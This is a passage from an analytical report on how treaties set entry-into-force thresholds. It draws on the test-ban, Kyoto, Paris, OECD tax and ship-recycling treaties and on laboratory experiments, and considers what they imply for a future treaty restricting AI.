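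| 95 per cent of the states on a list | United States | Not in force: 42 of the 44 needed, at most 36 reached |
| The five recognised powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Floated by Britain | Not in force: six of the eight missing |
| All 44 in Annex 2 | Adopted | Not in force: nine missing |

Every version that depended on the United States fails, including the moderate Swedish one. The long list has made it harder for the treaty to enter into force, but limiting it to the five recognised powers would not have been enough.

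Ramaker's proposal would have kept a list of required states without giving them a permanent veto. Most states would have had five years to bring in the countries they cared about. After that, 75 ratifications would have been enough, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference, where a two-thirds majority could still have put the treaty into effect. A state that had ratified but did not want to proceed without a rival could have deferred its obligations. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal, while India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest.

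A treaty that entered into force in 2001 would have bound France, Russia, the United Kingdom and 28 other Annex 2 states that had ratified by the end of February that year. It would not have bound the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. North Korea's six tests, between 2006 and 2017, would still not have violated the treaty. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, before any of these clauses would have taken effect.

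The clearest gain would have been inspections. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can demand a short-notice visit to a suspected test site, which the Arms Control Association regards as the reason accusations of very small tests are so hard to settle. But only parties would have had to admit inspectors. The United States alleges that China carried out such a test at Lop Nur in June 2020, and a treaty without China would have given nobody the right to inspect the site. Another party could have requested an inspection in Russia, but the United States could not have.

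Russia would also have found it harder to leave if the treaty had been in force. In 2023 it only had to withdraw its ratification. Under Article IX, a party must give six months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This would have required Russia to justify its withdrawal publicly and given others time to respond, though it would not have stopped a determined government.

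Johnson expects a larger effect over time, because states that first stay out of a treaty tend to join once it is in force. China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than two decades after it took effect. In 1997 the Clinton administration persuaded the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention partly by warning that the United States would otherwise be shut out of its governing posts. The Senate faced no such pressure when it considered the test ban in October 1999. But India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so membership of the test ban might have stalled too.

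The assumption that states would have ratified on the same dates is also generous. Britain, France and Russia ratified a treaty that could not bind them before it bound the United States and China. A plain count could have bound them while those two remained free to resume testing, and Russia in particular might have held back. Enough other states ratified that the treaty would probably still have entered into force, but with less effect on the states that mattered most. Because testing was already rare, a plain count would likely have brought a useful legal improvement, but a smaller one than the long delay might suggest.

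### Short lists and one that failed

Earlier drafters had also named states, usually with better results.

| Treaty | Named states | Ratifications needed in all | Signed or opened | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty on submarines and gases | British Empire, France, Italy, Japan, United States | 5 | 6 February 1922 | Never |
| Statute of the IAEA | Any three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | 18 | 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 |
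| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 3 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 43 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 22 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 in Annex 2 | 44 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |

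The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, required only the three governments that had negotiated it to join before it took effect. They knew that France and China were pursuing nuclear weapons and chose not to wait for either. Neither ever joined, and both continued testing in the atmosphere for years. France stopped after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973, arguing partly that the ban had become binding on all states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also left France and China off its list of required states. Johnson argues that it would probably never have taken effect if it had named every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968.

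The Biological Weapons Convention followed the same pattern. Article XIV required 22 ratifications, including those of the convention's three depositaries. France and China again stayed out at first, and both joined in 1984.

Article XXI of the IAEA's Statute was more flexible. It required 18 ratifications, including at least three from a group of five named states. This ensured that the agency would start with several leading nuclear countries, but that no single government, not even a superpower, could block it.

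A treaty that requires every listed state to ratify can fail even when the list is short, as the 1922 Washington treaty did. Its five signatories agreed to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and to ban poison gas in war, and under Article VI the treaty would take effect once all five had deposited their ratifications. Four did, but France objected to the submarine rules and did not ratify, so the gas ban failed too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 revived the gas ban without the submarine rules and without requiring particular states to join. Once a state ratified, it was bound toward the others that had joined. France ratified first, in 1926. The United States signed the protocol in 1925 but ratified it only in 1975, so a clause requiring every signatory to ratify would have delayed the protocol for half a century.

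### Choosing which states to name

A treaty that requires every named state to ratify is more likely to enter into force if the list is short. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of eventually ratifying, independently of the rest, a list of three would succeed 86 per cent of the time, a list of five 77 per cent and a list of 44 about 10 per cent. A rule that needed any three of five would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Real decisions are not independent, as the holdouts' links to one another show, and if every named state must ratify, a single state that is certain to refuse blocks the treaty however short the list is.

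The three governments named in the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 wanted those treaties and could get them approved at home. A signature does not prove that a government wants a treaty or can get it approved. France signed in 1922, and Clinton was the first leader to sign the comprehensive test ban, three years before the Senate rejected it. Drafters would do better to ask whether each government they plan to name has the votes to ratify and would still have them after an election.

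Drafters also need to ask whether the treaty would be worth starting without the named state. Nobody thought that a test ban depended on Bangladesh or Peru, and listing them only added ways for the treaty to fail. India was a harder case, but most delegations in Geneva would have accepted a treaty that began without it. The United States and China were harder still, as they would be in a treaty restricting AI. If a treaty is worthless without a country that will not ratify, it fails whether or not the clause names that country, as in the weakest-link game. The drafters then have to change what the treaty offers or demands, because rewording the entry-into-force clause will not get that country to ratify.

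## Requiring a share of a measured quantity

A share clause can make one state's participation necessary for the treaty to enter into force, even though the clause names no state. Before they settle the text, drafters can calculate whether any government could hold up the treaty in this way.

### The blocking rule

If a treaty requires the ratifying states to hold at least T per cent of the total, a state with more than 100 − T per cent can block its entry into force alone, because the other states together hold less than T per cent. With a threshold of 60 per cent, for example, a state needs more than 40 per cent to do so.

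Each refusal narrows the margin. Once states with R per cent have refused, the remaining margin is 100 − T − R, and every remaining state with a larger share than that becomes a blocking state. Under the 60 per cent threshold, a refusal by a state with 25 per cent cuts the margin from 40 points to 15, which allows a state with 20 per cent to block the treaty when it could not have done so before.

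A blocking state keeps this power when other states ratify. The power becomes more visible once all the willing states have joined, because entry into force then depends only on the blocking state's missing share.

### Kyoto after the American refusal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for the industrialised countries in Annex I of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Article 25 required at least 55 parties to the convention to ratify the protocol before it could enter into force, including Annex I parties that produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The report of the Kyoto conference includes a table of each party's emissions for calculating this share.

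The United States had 36.1 per cent, less than the 45 per cent it needed to block the protocol alone. In 2001 the Bush administration pulled out, arguing that compliance would cost too much and that the protocol treated developing countries too leniently. The remaining countries' share then exceeded the threshold by only 8.9 points, so Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could block the protocol alone, while Japan, with 8.5 per cent, fell just short. On 5 June 2002 Australia, with 2.1 per cent, announced that it would not ratify either, which cut the margin to 6.8 points. Japan could then have blocked the protocol, but it had ratified the day before.

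Iceland became the 55th country to ratify in May 2002, and for the next two and a half years only the emissions requirement remained unmet. By 2004 the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent of the group's emissions. Of those that had not, only the United States and Russia were each large enough to supply the other 11 points. *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (Physics Today, 2004) reported that Russia's ratification would "tip the scale on emissions".

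Russia had little to fear from the emission limit. Its industry had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, so its emissions were far below the 1990 level and it expected to have spare allowances to sell. The American refusal gave Russia more bargaining power, but it also made the protocol less valuable to Russia, because the United States would probably have been the largest buyer. Russia therefore had a further reason to ask for something in return.

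Russia made its first gain at the Marrakesh climate conference in November 2001, eight months after the American decision. Countries could count carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets, up to a limit, and Russia got its limit raised from 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. According to Inter Press Service, the other countries agreed because a Russian rejection would have looked like the protocol's collapse. The extra credits may not have been worth much, since Russia already had more allowances than it needed and had lost its best customer for them.

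The second gain was in trade. Russia needed the European Union's agreement to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU objected to Russia's low domestic gas prices as a subsidy to industry. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) called the protocol "a big, valuable card" in these talks. It thought the natural compromise was for Russia to raise domestic gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five or six years, which would have multiplied them by two and a half to three.

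The two sides reached a deal the next month, which India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* says required Russia only to double the price by 2010. At the summit on 21 May, President Putin promised to speed up progress towards ratification but did not promise that Russia would ratify. The environmental group Bellona reported that he still had concerns about the obligations. An unnamed Western official told the group that there had clearly been "horse-trading".

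These accounts rest on timing and observers' judgement, and the EU had its own commercial reasons to finish a negotiation that had lasted six years. But Bellona also noted that Putin had endorsed the protocol several times without allowing a parliamentary vote, and the vote came within months of the trade deal. When Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, it stated that the commitments would have "serious consequences for its social and economic development", according to WIPO's record. Russia did not enter the WTO until 2012, so European support was not enough to secure its entry.

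### Why Paris and Montreal avoided this

The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties and a 55 per cent share, but the share was of the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. China had 20.1 per cent of the official total and the United States 17.9 per cent, so the two could not have blocked entry into force by staying out. They would have needed Russia, whose 7.5 per cent would have brought the three countries' share to 45.5 per cent, just over the 45 per cent that the agreement could enter into force without.

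The Montreal Protocol's threshold of two-thirds of 1986 consumption left less room for refusals. The United States and the European Community as a whole each consumed a little under a third of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol covered. Neither could have blocked the protocol alone, but if either had refused to join, Japan and the Soviet Union could have blocked it.

| Treaty | Margin at the start (points) | Largest single share | Margin if that state refused | States that could then block |
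|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 33.3 | United States, just under 30% | About 4 | Japan and the Soviet Union, among others |
| Kyoto Protocol | 45 | United States, 36.1% | 8.9 | Russia |
| Paris Agreement | 45 | China, 20.1% | 24.9 | None |

By this arithmetic, the Montreal Protocol was easier to block than Kyoto. It still took effect on the earliest date its text allowed, with ratifications covering more than four-fifths of consumption, because the United States wanted it and ratified early. Barrett's account of the ozone problem suggests that the other large consumers also had their own reasons to act.

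The Paris Agreement took effect even faster. It opened for signature on 22 April 2016, China and the United States joined on 3 September, and it was in force on 4 November. Its threshold could be met with a wide margin, so no government could hold out for concessions as Russia had. The clause was probably only part of the reason for the speed, because each country also chose its own emissions target, which made ratification easier, and many governments hurried to finish before the American election that November.

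### The OECD's points table

The clearest modern case of a share clause that lets a single state block entry into force is in a tax treaty, the OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. The treaty would let countries tax part of the profits of large multinational companies that have customers there, even if the companies have no office there. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but more than 140 countries took part in the talks through a wider forum, the Inclusive Framework. The rules would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and profits above 10 per cent of revenue, and would reallocate a quarter of the profit above that level. The OECD (2023) estimated that this would shift the right to tax about $200 billion of profits a year.

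Article 48 requires ratification by at least 30 states that together hold at least 600 points. Annex I distributes the points, roughly 1,000 in all, based on where the parent companies of the multinationals concerned have their headquarters.

| Jurisdiction | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 486 |
| China | 94 |
| Hong Kong | 88 |
| France | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
| Germany | 45 |
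| Switzerland | 34 |
| Ireland | 21 |
| India, Netherlands, Spain | 15 each |
| Korea | 11 |
| Belgium | 9 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Denmark | 4 |
| Mexico, Saudi Arabia | 2 each |
| All others | 0 |
| **Total** | **999** |

A state needs more than 399 points to block this treaty alone, and only the United States has that many. If every other country ratified, they would have 513 points, 87 too few. If the United States ratified, the others would need only 114 points between them, and blocking the treaty would require all seven of the next-largest jurisdictions on the list to refuse.

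Only 17 states have any points, so at least 13 of the 30 required ratifications have to come from states with none. Hong Kong also has points, but it cannot ratify by itself, and its points are added to China's if China extends the convention to it. Without the 30-state requirement, the United States and China could have met the threshold by themselves, with 668 points, if China had included Hong Kong.

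Once both conditions are satisfied, the states that have ratified must meet within three months and vote on whether and when to bring the treaty into force. The decision needs a simple majority of those states, and the states in favour must again have 600 points. If they fail to agree, they meet again every six months, or less often if they choose.

This second vote gives some ratifying states another chance to block. If the states that have ratified hold C points in total, any one of them with more than C − 600 points can stop the decision. Any state with points could do so if the total were exactly 600, while at 668 a state would need more than 68. Even if every country ratified, the United States would keep its veto at this stage, so it could join the convention and still prevent it from entering into force.

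The convention would terminate if a withdrawal left the remaining parties with fewer than 550 points in the same table. On the Annex I figures, a withdrawal by the United States would always terminate it.

A lower threshold would have removed the American veto but created others. At 500 points, the rest of the world could have brought the treaty into force with 13 points to spare. Eleven of those jurisdictions have more than 13 points, so any one of them could have blocked the treaty if the United States refused to join. One is India, whose objections to several provisions are recorded in the text's footnotes.

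### Where the tax convention stands in 2026

The convention has never reached the ratification stage. The OECD published the text in October 2023, but it was not yet open for signature because some members still disagreed on details. The tax website OECD Pillars (2023) noted that the treaty's success depended on the United States, where ratification needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In June 2024 only one jurisdiction objected to adopting the text, according to a later OECD report to the G20.

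Jefferson VanderWolk, a former head of the OECD's tax treaty division, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026) that the plan was "effectively dead on arrival" once Congress learned in 2022 that it would cost the United States revenue. On his account, American ratification had already become very unlikely a year before the drafters published the clause that required it. President Trump ended American participation by a memorandum on 20 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*).

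Talks on taxing digital business have since revived a little, but they are not based on this text. VanderWolk reports that American negotiators will discuss new approaches as long as nobody brings back the old plan. In April 2026 the OECD told the G20 that countries wanted to return to the subject, but it gave no timeline, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reported in May that the G7 countries, including the United States, expected a progress report by the end of 2026.

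The other governments could have set a lower threshold and gone ahead, like the nine states in the ten-state game, but they had little reason to. The bargain itself was a bigger obstacle than Article 48. The convention requires its parties to drop digital services taxes on all companies, so France, Britain and others would have given up taxes that fall largely on American firms, while the United States would have had no duty to prevent double taxation in return.

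### Counting ships

Shipping treaties use share clauses because a few registries hold most of the world's fleet. Under the Hong Kong Convention, which governments adopted in 2009 to make the scrapping of ships safer and cleaner, three conditions had to hold at once:

- at least 15 states had ratified
- their fleets made up at least 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage
- their yards had enough recycling capacity, equal to at least 3 per cent of their own combined fleets.

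The convention measured capacity by adding up each ratifying state's busiest year of recycling in the previous ten.

No registry could block the convention alone, because that would have required more than 60 per cent of world tonnage and the largest registry has about a sixth. Recycling is much more concentrated. Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey scrap nearly all large ships, so the third condition gave a few countries with small fleets the power to block the convention.

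The denominator in that condition is the fleet of the ratifying states, not the world fleet, so a new ratification can move the treaty further from taking effect. If the ratifying states have ships totaling 600 million tons, they need a recycling capacity of 18 million tons. If a registry with 200 million tons and no scrapyards then ratifies, the requirement rises to 24 million. Governments with large fleets and governments with scrapyards therefore have to join at roughly the same pace.

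Bangladesh and Liberia both joined the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling on 26 June 2023. Bangladesh added the missing recycling capacity, and Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, added the missing tonnage. The 22 member states then had about 46 per cent of the world fleet's tonnage, and their annual recycling capacity equalled 3.3 per cent of their own fleets' tonnage. After a two-year wait, the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption.

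Tonnage also shifts without any government acting, because shipowners build, scrap and re-register ships. In November 2015, the Ballast Water Management Convention was less than half a percentage point short of the 35 per cent of tonnage it required. It stayed short until Finland, which has a small fleet, joined in September 2016.

### Choosing the quantity and the total

The best quantity to count is whatever makes a state's participation matter, even when something else is easier to measure. The OECD's points are based on company headquarters. But the duty to relieve double taxation, which is the main burden of that treaty, falls first on the places where a company earns the highest profit relative to its payroll and equipment. According to the OECD's 2023 overview, those are typically places where the company holds many of its intangible assets, such as patents. A country can therefore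 have few headquarters and still carry much of the burden. The drafters addressed this gap only loosely, by telling ratifying states to consider such countries' participation when they vote on the starting date. The Hong Kong Convention handles a similar split better by setting separate conditions for fleets and scrapyards.

The choice of total matters as much. Kyoto counted only industrialised countries' emissions, which gave Russia 17.4 per cent of the total. In 1990, Russia produced roughly 11 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from energy and industry, and the United States about 22 per cent. If the clause had required 55 per cent of that larger total, the American refusal would have left a margin of about 23 points, so Russia could not have blocked the protocol alone.

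But countries such as China and India, which Kyoto did not require to cut emissions, could then have supplied much of the 55 per cent, and the protocol might have started with few of the states that had obligations under it. A narrow total ensures that the states with obligations take part, but gives each of them a larger share and so more power to block the treaty by refusing to join. Drafters who want to secure these states' participation and limit that power could require a lower percentage of the narrow total, or add a second condition based on the wide one.

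### Fixing the year and the figures

Kyoto's base year mattered because national emissions moved in opposite directions during the 1990s. By 2000, Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third and America's had risen. In later national inventories, the American share of the industrialised total for 2000 was above 40 per cent. If the clause had used those figures, the American refusal would have left a margin of less than 5 points above the threshold, and Russia, Japan and Germany could each have blocked the protocol. The older base year thus inflated Russia's share but kept other states from gaining the power to block the protocol.

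Choosing a base year that has already passed also prevents states from changing their real shares to gain influence, though they can still distort the figures they report. The Kyoto Protocol dealt with this by accepting only the figures that industrialised countries had submitted in their first national reports by the day it was adopted. This settled the numbers but left out countries that had not reported in time, including Ukraine, whose 1990 emissions were larger than Britain's.

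The Paris Agreement used the latest emissions figures that each country had submitted by the date of adoption. China's were for 2005, India's for 2000 and the United States' for 2013. India therefore counted for only 4.1 per cent of the world total, well below its real share by 2015. The difference in years did no harm because no country was close to having a veto. With a tighter threshold, a government could have gained or lost a veto because of the age of its figures.

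Somebody also has to confirm that the ratifying states have reached the threshold. This was awkward under the Montreal Protocol, which did not define the consumption total. The Hong Kong Convention needed a separate IMO resolution on how to calculate recycling capacity. The OECD's drafters avoided the problem by printing the points in an annex, so anyone can add them up. Kyoto falls in between, since the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, a booklet with the full text, reproduces the emissions table but notes that the table is not part of the protocol.

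Figures in an annex are certain but become outdated. Treaties usually put material likely to change in an annex because parties can amend it without reopening the rest of the text. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice (2025) illustrates this advantage with the Kyoto Protocol's annexes, but warns that any amendment requiring ratification takes far longer than a decision by the parties' regular conference.

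Neither route helps before the treaty enters into force. The OECD convention requires its Conference of the Parties to update the points, including those for entry into force, but the conference first meets after the treaty has entered into force. Until then the original table applies, no matter how many companies move or fall below the revenue limit. The test-ban treaty's list of 44 states has the same defect.

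The remedy is to let the states that have ratified update the figures before the treaty is in force. The text could name a data source, set dates for recalculation and require a large majority to accept the new figures. However, a recalculation could allow a state to block entry into force after others had ratified on the assumption that it could not. A fixed table is probably better for emissions or tonnage, which change slowly. But computing capacity for AI can double within a year or two, so a fixed table could be badly out of date before enough governments had ratified.

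## Setting how high the threshold stands

Drafters have to choose a number whether the clause counts states or shares. A higher number leaves fewer outsiders to benefit for free, but fewer refusals are then enough to keep the treaty from entering into force. The game models do not establish which effect is larger, so economists have tested thresholds in experiments where students play for small sums of money.

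### Letting the players choose

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, a 2011 working paper by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, reports an experiment in which 72 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, the players first voted on how many of them had to join an agreement before it took effect. For a minute they could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes won. They then decided one at a time whether to join, knowing how many others had already joined or refused. If enough joined, each member paid 10 points, and otherwise nobody paid.

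In half of the groups, each payment was worth an average of 4.5 points to every player. These groups did best when all six players joined the agreement, which gave each player an average of 27 points instead of the 10 they had without one. In the other groups, payments after the third added nothing. If three players joined, they got about 13.5 points each and the outsiders got 23.5. If all six joined, everyone got about 13.5.

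| | Everyone needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 120 | 120 |
| Rounds in which players chose the best threshold | 86 | 59 |
| Agreements that took effect under that threshold | 82 of 86 (95%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Agreements that took effect under any threshold | 102 (85%) | 57 (48%) |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The last row understates the difference. With no agreement, players would have earned 37 per cent of the maximum in the first case and 54 per cent in the second. When groups needed everyone, they captured about 80 per cent of the extra earnings an agreement could bring, compared with 32 per cent when three were enough.

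An agreement of three paid every member more than no agreement, so players who cared only about money would never have let it fail. In 31 rounds the groups chose a threshold of six although three would have been enough, and 22 of those agreements (71 per cent) took effect, a higher rate than under the efficient threshold of three. Groups that voted for six may have been more cooperative to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

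### Why players refused an agreement that paid

McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to aversion to inequality. They use a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player who earns less than others suffers a loss equal to the average amount by which the other players are ahead, multiplied by a number α that measures how much the player minds. In an agreement of three, the three non-members each finish 10 points ahead of a member, which averages 6 points across the member's five fellow players. Joining earns the member 3.5 points, so a player with an α above about 0.58 would rather have no agreement.

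The same calculation can be applied to the ten-state game, where outsiders always finish 4 points ahead of members.

| Threshold | Each member nets | Average lead of the other nine | α above which a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | Never |

A threshold of five works only if members hardly mind the advantage that states outside the treaty have. With a threshold of eight or nine, a state would refuse to join only if it intensely resented that advantage.

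Of the 31 three-player agreements that failed, 18 failed because of players who had voted for a threshold of three. This is consistent with the model, in which a player who minds inequality may want three others to form an agreement but prefer no agreement to being one of the three. But the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so some players may have refused in order to push others into joining the next time.

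McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, made that tactic less useful by reshuffling their groups of ten every round. With a threshold of three, agreements took effect in 96 per cent of attempts when outsiders finished 7 experimental dollars ahead of members, and in 75 per cent when they finished 15 ahead. With a threshold of six, the rates were 87 and 62 per cent. On average, the larger lead cut the success rate by 23 percentage points and the higher threshold by 12. The experimenters ran the four versions at two universities, but each average draws equally on both.

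A threshold of six players out of ten seems to have done slightly worse than a threshold of three, though the difference was too small to be certain. One likely reason is that five refusals are enough to defeat a threshold of six, whereas it takes eight to defeat a threshold of three. The higher threshold had been expected to help, because it leaves fewer outsiders to resent.

### Strict, lax and two-step rules

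In those experiments, the players or their payoffs determined the threshold. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) imposed it themselves in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, which makes the comparison cleaner. They put 196 students into groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed to a common fund returned 0.4 points to each of the four. Members of an agreement had to contribute all their points. If all four joined, each ended with 32 points. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, each member ended with 24 and the outsider with 44.

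Some groups needed all four players and others needed three. A third set needed all four at first but, if that attempt failed, could try again with a threshold of three.

| Rule | Rounds with four members | Rounds with three members | Rounds with no agreement | Average payment (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | – | 43% | 13.6 |
| Three of four | 9% | 35% | 56% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three | 35% | 18% | 47% | 12.4 |

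Lowering the threshold did not produce more agreements, because each player became less willing to join, which cancelled the advantage of needing fewer members. Even the players who stayed out averaged only about 27 points under the weaker rule, compared with 28 for all players under the strict one.

The two-step rule resembles Ramaker's proposal for the test ban, which would have replaced a required list with a simple count after five years. Players who knew they would get a second chance were less willing to join the first time. Full agreements formed at the first step in only about a third of rounds, compared with 57 per cent under the strict rule. This is some evidence that governments will refuse to join if they expect the others to rewrite the clause. The second step succeeded in only about 29 per cent of attempts, while groups that had a threshold of three from the start succeeded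 in 44 per cent. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the first failure as a sign that somebody intended to free ride. Still, average payments were not significantly lower under the two-step rule than under the strict rule, so a fallback may do little harm.

The experiments differ on how many people insist on full membership. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) describes a game in which players could form a group of any size, and its members then voted on whether to bind themselves. Most of the groups that did so included every player, which suggests a strong dislike of free riders. Gerber and colleagues saw many groups tolerate one outsider and estimated that at most a third of their players were strongly averse to inequality. McEvoy and Stranlund point out that players in the Kosfeld game joined before they knew what membership would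 require, so uncertainty could also explain the large groups. Governments face less of this uncertainty because they have a treaty's text before they ratify it.

### Larger groups

The case for a strict threshold weakens quickly as groups grow. *Critical Mass in Collective Action* (Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu, 2023) reports an experiment with 297 students in Bangkok, in groups of three, five, nine and eleven. Each player could pay 4 or 6 tokens towards a project that would give everyone 12. Some sessions required payment from half of the group and others from all of it. Players did not get their tokens back if the project failed. Governments likewise cannot recover the political effort of ratifying a treaty that never enters into force, a loss that the other experiments leave out.

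In groups of three at the lower cost, about 81 per cent of players paid when the project needed everyone to pay, and 24 per cent paid when it needed half. Requiring everyone raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points. In groups of five, the advantage shrank to about 6 points. Groups of nine and eleven almost never succeeded under either rule. Players in large groups were still more willing to pay when everyone had to, but not by enough for everyone to pay.

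Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, found the same weakness in the Kosfeld game, where groups of eight or twelve almost never formed an institution. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation*, an experiment on voting rules, also found full membership unlikely in large groups. These results, along with the test-ban treaty's list of 44 required ratifiers, are reasons not to require every state to join a treaty open to nearly 200. They do not rule out a strict requirement for three or four central states and a looser one for the rest.

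### Demanding treaties and wide membership

How high a threshold can go also depends on what the treaty requires of its members. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested three ways of setting obligations among four players with different resources and interests, though they did not vary a threshold. In one version, each player made a separate pledge, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In another, the participating players had to agree unanimously on a package with a tailored figure for each of them. In the third, each player proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound all who took part.

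When the experimenters enforced the agreements, investment reached 83 per cent of the best possible level under the common minimum, compared with 45 per cent under separate pledges and 48 per cent under tailored packages. Participation was between 82 and 88 per cent in all three versions. Tailored packages did badly mainly because 57 per cent of the negotiations ended without a deal. The deals players reached were ambitious, at 87 per cent of the best level. The common minimum also did best without enforcement, though enforcement helped it more than it helped the alternatives.

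The common minimum worked because nobody could be committed to more than they had proposed, so a high offer carried little risk. A threshold similarly protects a state from acting alone. The experiment suggests that a demanding treaty does not necessarily drive members away if its main obligation is simple and applies to all of them equally. Equal duties are harder to write for states with very unequal capabilities, because the same limit may take away one state's lead while barely affecting another.

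*Contesting an International Environmental Agreement* (Cole, Lake and Zissimos, 2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion by modelling politics inside each country. Lobbies for and against the treaty compete over ratification, and how hard they fight depends partly on whether they expect other countries to ratify. If their country's ratification would meet the threshold and bring the treaty into force, they are fighting over cuts in every member country, but if the treaty will start anyway, they are fighting only over what their own country's membership adds. In the model, deeper commitments provoke stronger resistance at home, so they are best paired with a lower threshold.

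A rough calculation, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose each of ten countries has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying a modest treaty, independently of the others. The chance that at least nine ratify is about 74 per cent. If a more demanding text cuts each country's chance to 70 per cent, the chance that at least nine ratify falls to about 15 per cent, but the chance that at least six ratify is still about 85 per cent.

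This does not contradict the experiments, which deal with a different reason for refusing. Students in a laboratory don't need a parliament's approval, and they refuse mostly because others would free-ride, which a higher threshold prevents. A higher threshold does little to help a government that wants the treaty but lacks the votes at home, and it may well delay the treaty for all the others. Drafters therefore need to know why each reluctant government is reluctant before they decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

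### What ratification records add

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that minimum participation rules make ratification easier because they reduce the harm from uncertainty about what other states will do. Barrett and the IPCC also describe this coordinating role. The claim is hard to test with ratification records because negotiators do not set thresholds at random. They can risk a high threshold when they already expect many states to join, which would make high thresholds look more effective than they are. They may also demand a high threshold because they distrust one another, which would bias the comparison the other way.

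The timing of ratifications is also hard to interpret. They may speed up near the threshold because governments see a chance to bring the treaty into force, or because a treaty gets that close only if many states want it. Outside events can also hurry governments, as the approaching American election did with the Paris Agreement.

A larger set of treaties offers some evidence against a trade-off between demanding obligations and wide membership. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* covers more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Treaties with more specific obligations had slightly fewer ratifications, but the difference was not statistically significant. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification either.

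Selection bias weakens this finding too. Negotiators usually soften a text until enough governments will accept it, so the treaties that would have driven states away were either never signed or were signed in a milder form. Specific wording is also a poor measure of how much a treaty demands, since a text can describe in detail what its members already do.

Counting ratifications also doesn't show whether members changed their behaviour. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in participating countries with a weighted average of those in non-participants. It finds that the states with commitments under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were mostly rich democracies that were likely to cut emissions anyway. After adjusting for this, it detects no effect of either treaty on emissions. Using the same method, it finds a sharp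 reduction from the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling. Participation in Kigali was similar to that in Paris. The paper attributes the difference to Kigali's ability to deny benefits to states that stay out or cheat, whereas a climate treaty cannot withhold a stable climate from them.

If that is right, a treaty can have both wide membership and real restraint, but a high threshold alone will not produce them. According to the paper, the threat of the treaty's collapse works best in small groups, as it does in the coalition models.

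### From students to rival powers

The participants in the laboratory experiments had very little at stake. In the McEvoy and Stranlund experiment, a player who blocked an agreement to spite a free rider gave up only 20 or 30 American cents. A government that blocks a treaty it wants may lose much more, so it might tolerate an outsider's advantage that a student would not. The experimenters also guaranteed that members kept their promises, except in the unenforced part of the Schmidt and Ockenfels study. Rival governments can't be sure that the other side will comply after ratifying, and a higher threshold does not reduce that risk.

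In another way, the experiments may understate the problem. Students who lose out to a free rider suffer only the unfairness, while a state that restrains itself may give a rival time to gain military or economic power. Realist scholars argue that governments will resist a treaty that benefits a rival more, even if they would gain from it themselves. The United States and China could each refuse limits on AI that left the other free to continue, even if neither cared about fairness. For them, the effect of an outsider's lead could be much larger than the 23 percentage points in the laboratory.

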